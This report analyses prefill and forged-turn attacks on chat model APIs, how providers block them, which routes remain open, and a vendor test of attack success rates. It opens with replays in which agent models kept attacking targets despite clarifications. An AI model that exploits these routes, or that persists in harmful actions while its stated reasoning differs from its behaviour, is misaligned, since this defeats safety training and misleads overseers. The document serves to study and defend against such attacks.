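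When an edit does not change the action, the result is harder to interpret. Mythos 5's behaviour under the 16 clarifications shows that missing those facts was not the only reason it attacked. The model might have disregarded the new facts, explained them away or followed the old plan without using them. Similarly, a right answer may not show whether a model corrected an error or bypassed it. In practice, the result means that an agent's answer to a direct question may be a poor guide to what it will do when it resumes its task.

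Perturbation tests also cannot reveal a consideration that the model never wrote down. In AISI's replays of the incident, models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued the attack, depending on the model. The remaining runs contained no such reasoning for a researcher to edit or a monitor to read.

Finally, these tests measure tendencies over many replays, but a monitor has to judge a single new record. Even if a model's reasoning usually controls its actions, a particular claim in that reasoning may be false. A monitor can check a claim such as "this target is simulated" against the task's instructions and the tool results before accepting it as an excuse for an action.

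## API design: who may write in the model's turn

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides what developers' software may send to it through the *API* (application programming interface), so the company can block some insertions before they reach the model. But blocking prefills affects honest developers and researchers as well as attackers, because prefills also have ordinary uses.

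### What developers used prefills for

Besides setting a format such as JSON, a prefill can make the model skip its introduction. For example, a developer who needs only a translation can start the reply with "Here is the translation:" (Kien Do, Trend Micro, April 2026). In a role-play, starting each reply with the character's name helps the model stay in character.

Developers can also use prefills to finish an answer that a length limit or a lost connection has cut off, by sending the unfinished text back for the model to continue. All these uses rely on the same commitment that attackers exploit, which is the model's tendency to complete half-written text, whether it is a JSON object or a harmful answer.

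### An unfinished final turn

The simplest way to block prefills is to reject any request that ends with an assistant message. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Its developer guide *Thinking* states that the rule applies to every Claude model from version 4.6 on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the rule still holds for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

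Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.6 called prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models, but did not explicitly give this as the reason for the change. Some older models still accept prefills when reasoning is turned off. Anthropic has scheduled one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to retire on November 30, 2026. After that, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 appear to be the only models on Anthropic's own API that will still accept prefills.

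Do reports that Anthropic recommended *structured outputs* and system prompt instructions as replacements. With structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema describing the required fields, and the API guarantees that the reply fits it. This works well for JSON. A system prompt can ask for a role or a tone, but it does not fix the first words of the reply.

### Forged earlier turns

The developer's software normally supplies the whole conversation so far with each request to a chat API, so whoever sends the request can include a reply that the model never gave. A ban on unfinished final model turns does not prevent this, because the invented reply can come earlier in a conversation that ends with a user message. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to invented histories in which it had already cooperated with misuse, though less so than other models.

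This route is hard to close because legitimate conversations also contain replies that the current model did not write. For example, a developer may switch models partway through. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation explains how to include a turn from another company's model.

### Edited reasoning

Outsiders cannot insert text into Claude's actual reasoning. Anthropic gives developers the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and any readable version is a summary. When a developer sends the encrypted block back with the next request, the API checks a signature to confirm that Claude produced it. If someone types text into a block that came back empty, the API ignores that text.

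Claude Fable 5.1 added a further check in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, a reasoning block becomes invalid if anyone changes the system prompt, the tools or a message before it. The API then returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the invalid reasoning. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same check. On these four models, it applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

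Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the company added this check to protect against *distillation*, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

The check therefore protects the reasoning but not the visible conversation. Developers may omit earlier reasoning except in tasks that use tools, so the check cannot detect an invented history that contains no reasoning blocks.

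### Forced tool calls and formats

Some APIs let a developer require the model to call a tool, such as a search function. On Claude models that allow this, the reply starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning. The model cannot answer or refuse in text first, even though the developer has not written its words.

Anthropic ended support for forced tool calls with Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also reject them. Anthropic doesn't list Haiku 5.5 among the models that reject forced calls, so it apparently still accepts them. According to the company, a forced call skips the reasoning, so the model does its working inside the tool's input, which makes that input worse. Developers can instead name the tool in the prompt and use a strict mode that guarantees the format of any call the model makes.

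The change may also make the models safer, since GPT-OSS-120B answered more harmful requests when Struppek and colleagues skipped its reasoning. But that was a different model, and they skipped the reasoning in a different way.

Structured outputs could still let callers put some text in the model's turn. If a schema allows only one wording at some point in the reply, the model has to produce that wording. To prevent this completely, a provider would have to limit how much fixed text a schema can contain.

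### Models that anyone can run

None of these rules apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Common programs for serving such models, including Ollama and vLLM, accept a final assistant message by default, according to Do. A company that offers an open model through its own API can add the check there, but can't impose it on people who download the model. In the largest prefill test, most open-weight models complied with nearly every harmful request.

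| Route | Restriction on Claude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished final turn | API rejects it from Claude 4.6 on | Prefilling the last older models |
| Forged earlier turn | No general ban | Inventing a history without reasoning blocks |
| Edited reasoning | Encryption and signatures | Placing imitation reasoning in an earlier visible turn |
| Forced tool call | API rejects it on most models since Fable 5.1 | Forcing a call on Haiku 5.5 |

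### Trend Micro's test

Do's article reports a test of 11 models from four providers, using 14 kinds of insertion. The insertions were meant to get the model to write malicious code or reveal its system prompt. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Where it ran | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 8.3% |
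| Qwen3-32B | Own server | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own server | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Own server | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | Blocked by the API |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | Blocked by the API |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon Bedrock | Blocked by the API |

Whether DeepSeek-R1 can be prefilled depends on the API. Amazon's service rejected every attempt because the last message did not come from the user. The same model answered nearly every harmful request in Struppek and colleagues' test, which had no such check. Amazon's check protects users of its service but does not make the model itself safer.

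The other rates are lower than those from the attack studies, partly because Do counted single attempts. Fourteen attempts with a 15.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 91% of the time if they were independent, which real attempts are not.

The test has several weaknesses. The article gives no success rates without a prefill, so GPT-4o's 6 successes in 420 attempts might have occurred anyway. Most of the successful attacks also included forged earlier turns, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the unfinished final turn. Fourteen kinds of insertion, two goals and 30 prompts per goal should give 840 attempts per model, but the article reports 420, and its results list only ten of the 11 models.

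### Whether the model really continued the turn

An API can accept a final assistant message without letting the model continue it. The software may instead close the message and open a new assistant turn. The prefill then becomes an insertion in a past turn, which makes it easier for the model to reverse itself.

One of Do's examples suggests that this happened with GPT-4o. The inserted text opened a JSON object and stopped just before the value of a field called "response". GPT-4o's reply opened a second JSON object with a field called "script". A model continuing the first object would more naturally have filled in the missing value. The example isn't conclusive, since a model can also continue badly, but it casts doubt on whether the GPT-4o results measure prefilling at all.

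Testers can check whether an API lets the model continue a prefilled turn by inserting harmless text that stops partway through an unusual word. If the reply regularly supplies the missing letters, the model is continuing the turn. If the reply restarts the sentence, the API has probably opened a new turn. The paper *Do* reports no check of this kind.

Outsiders are similarly uncertain about other providers' rules. According to Do, OpenAI's own API blocks prefills, but Brůna and colleagues found that OpenAI's interfaces ignored the supplied text. In either case, the model does not continue the attacker's text. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do wrote on the company's forum that it had no plans to allow prefills because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

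In Do's test, Google's cloud service accepted a prefilled assistant message for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Brůna and colleagues also used prefills with a newer Gemini model and a hosted DeepSeek model. Neither study covers Mistral. Providers can change what their interfaces accept at any time, so these results may be out of date.

### Broken applications

Do recommends rejecting any request that ends with an assistant message and expects "no impact on normal usage", but one developer's report suggests otherwise. cormierjohn's *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* describes an application that failed when it sent prefills to Claude Opus 4.7 through the data company Databricks. The developer worked around this with a small program that deleted the final assistant message before passing the request on. This prevented the error but, as the developer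 noted, worsened results without warning for any software that needed the prefill.

A Databricks employee blamed the company's own service and suggested sending requests with prefills directly to Anthropic. That would not have helped, because Anthropic's API also rejects prefills for Opus 4.7.

Software between developers and models has also had to adapt. Agno, a framework for building agents, had silent failures and malformed requests after the change. It now adds a user message whenever a conversation ends with an assistant turn (Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). The request goes through, but the model starts a new reply instead of finishing the old one. A researcher using such a framework could believe they were testing a prefill when they were not.

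Removing forced tool calls caused similar problems. LiteLLM, which translates requests between providers' formats, warns that requests with a required tool call worked on Fable 5 but fail on Fable 5.1. Structured outputs can replace forced tool calls for some users, but organizations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use them with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic tells these organizations to check the output format in their own code.

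The history check also affects developers who edit conversations for good reasons. For example, a developer who deletes a password from an earlier message must also remove every reasoning block that follows the password's first appearance, and Anthropic notes that Claude then works without that reasoning.

### What outside researchers lose

Outside researchers can no longer put half a sentence in a current Claude model's reply and see whether the model recovers. They also cannot resample from a chosen sentence in its reasoning, because Anthropic never returns the raw text. They will find it harder to run safety tests that begin partway through misconduct, because they can insert only complete earlier turns.

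Researchers can still replay past conversations with a new model, as Anthropic did when it gave Opus 4.6 conversations in which older models had behaved badly. They can also give a model an edited summary of earlier work, as AISI did, if they leave out the original reasoning.

Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, through its External Researcher Access Program, and this could help them repeat older prefill experiments. The Anthropic release notes contain no similar offer of prefill access to current models, so outsiders cannot measure whether newer models have become better at recovering. Anthropic can still run such tests internally, but others have to rely on its account of the results.

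### Labels and research access

A provider could accept inserted text but label it with a new marker that identifies it as the developer's words. A model trained on that marker might still complete a prefilled JSON object while giving less weight to a prefilled opening that agrees to a request. How well this would work against a determined attacker is an open question.

Anthropic already offers a labelled alternative to one common kind of insertion. A developer who wants to remind an agent of something can add a system message that lasts for one turn. Anthropic recommends this over inserting the reminder into an earlier message and deleting it later.

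A provider could sign Claude's visible text as well as its reasoning. The API could then accept unsigned assistant turns but mark them as unverified. Imported conversations would still work, and the model would not have to treat invented turns as its own.

A provider can also keep conversations on its own server. Anthropic has offered this as an option since November 2026, to make requests smaller and faster. If it were compulsory, nobody could rewrite a turn that the server already held. But a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, so an application that resumes after a longer pause has to send the history again.

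Labels would spoil some research, because a model may abandon text more readily when told that someone else wrote it. Researchers who study commitment would therefore still need unlabelled prefills. A provider could limit these to approved accounts, much as Anthropic already limits Mythos 5.2 to organizations it has verified, and keep records of their use. Researchers could then run the same insertion with and without the label to measure how much of a model's recovery depends on the label.
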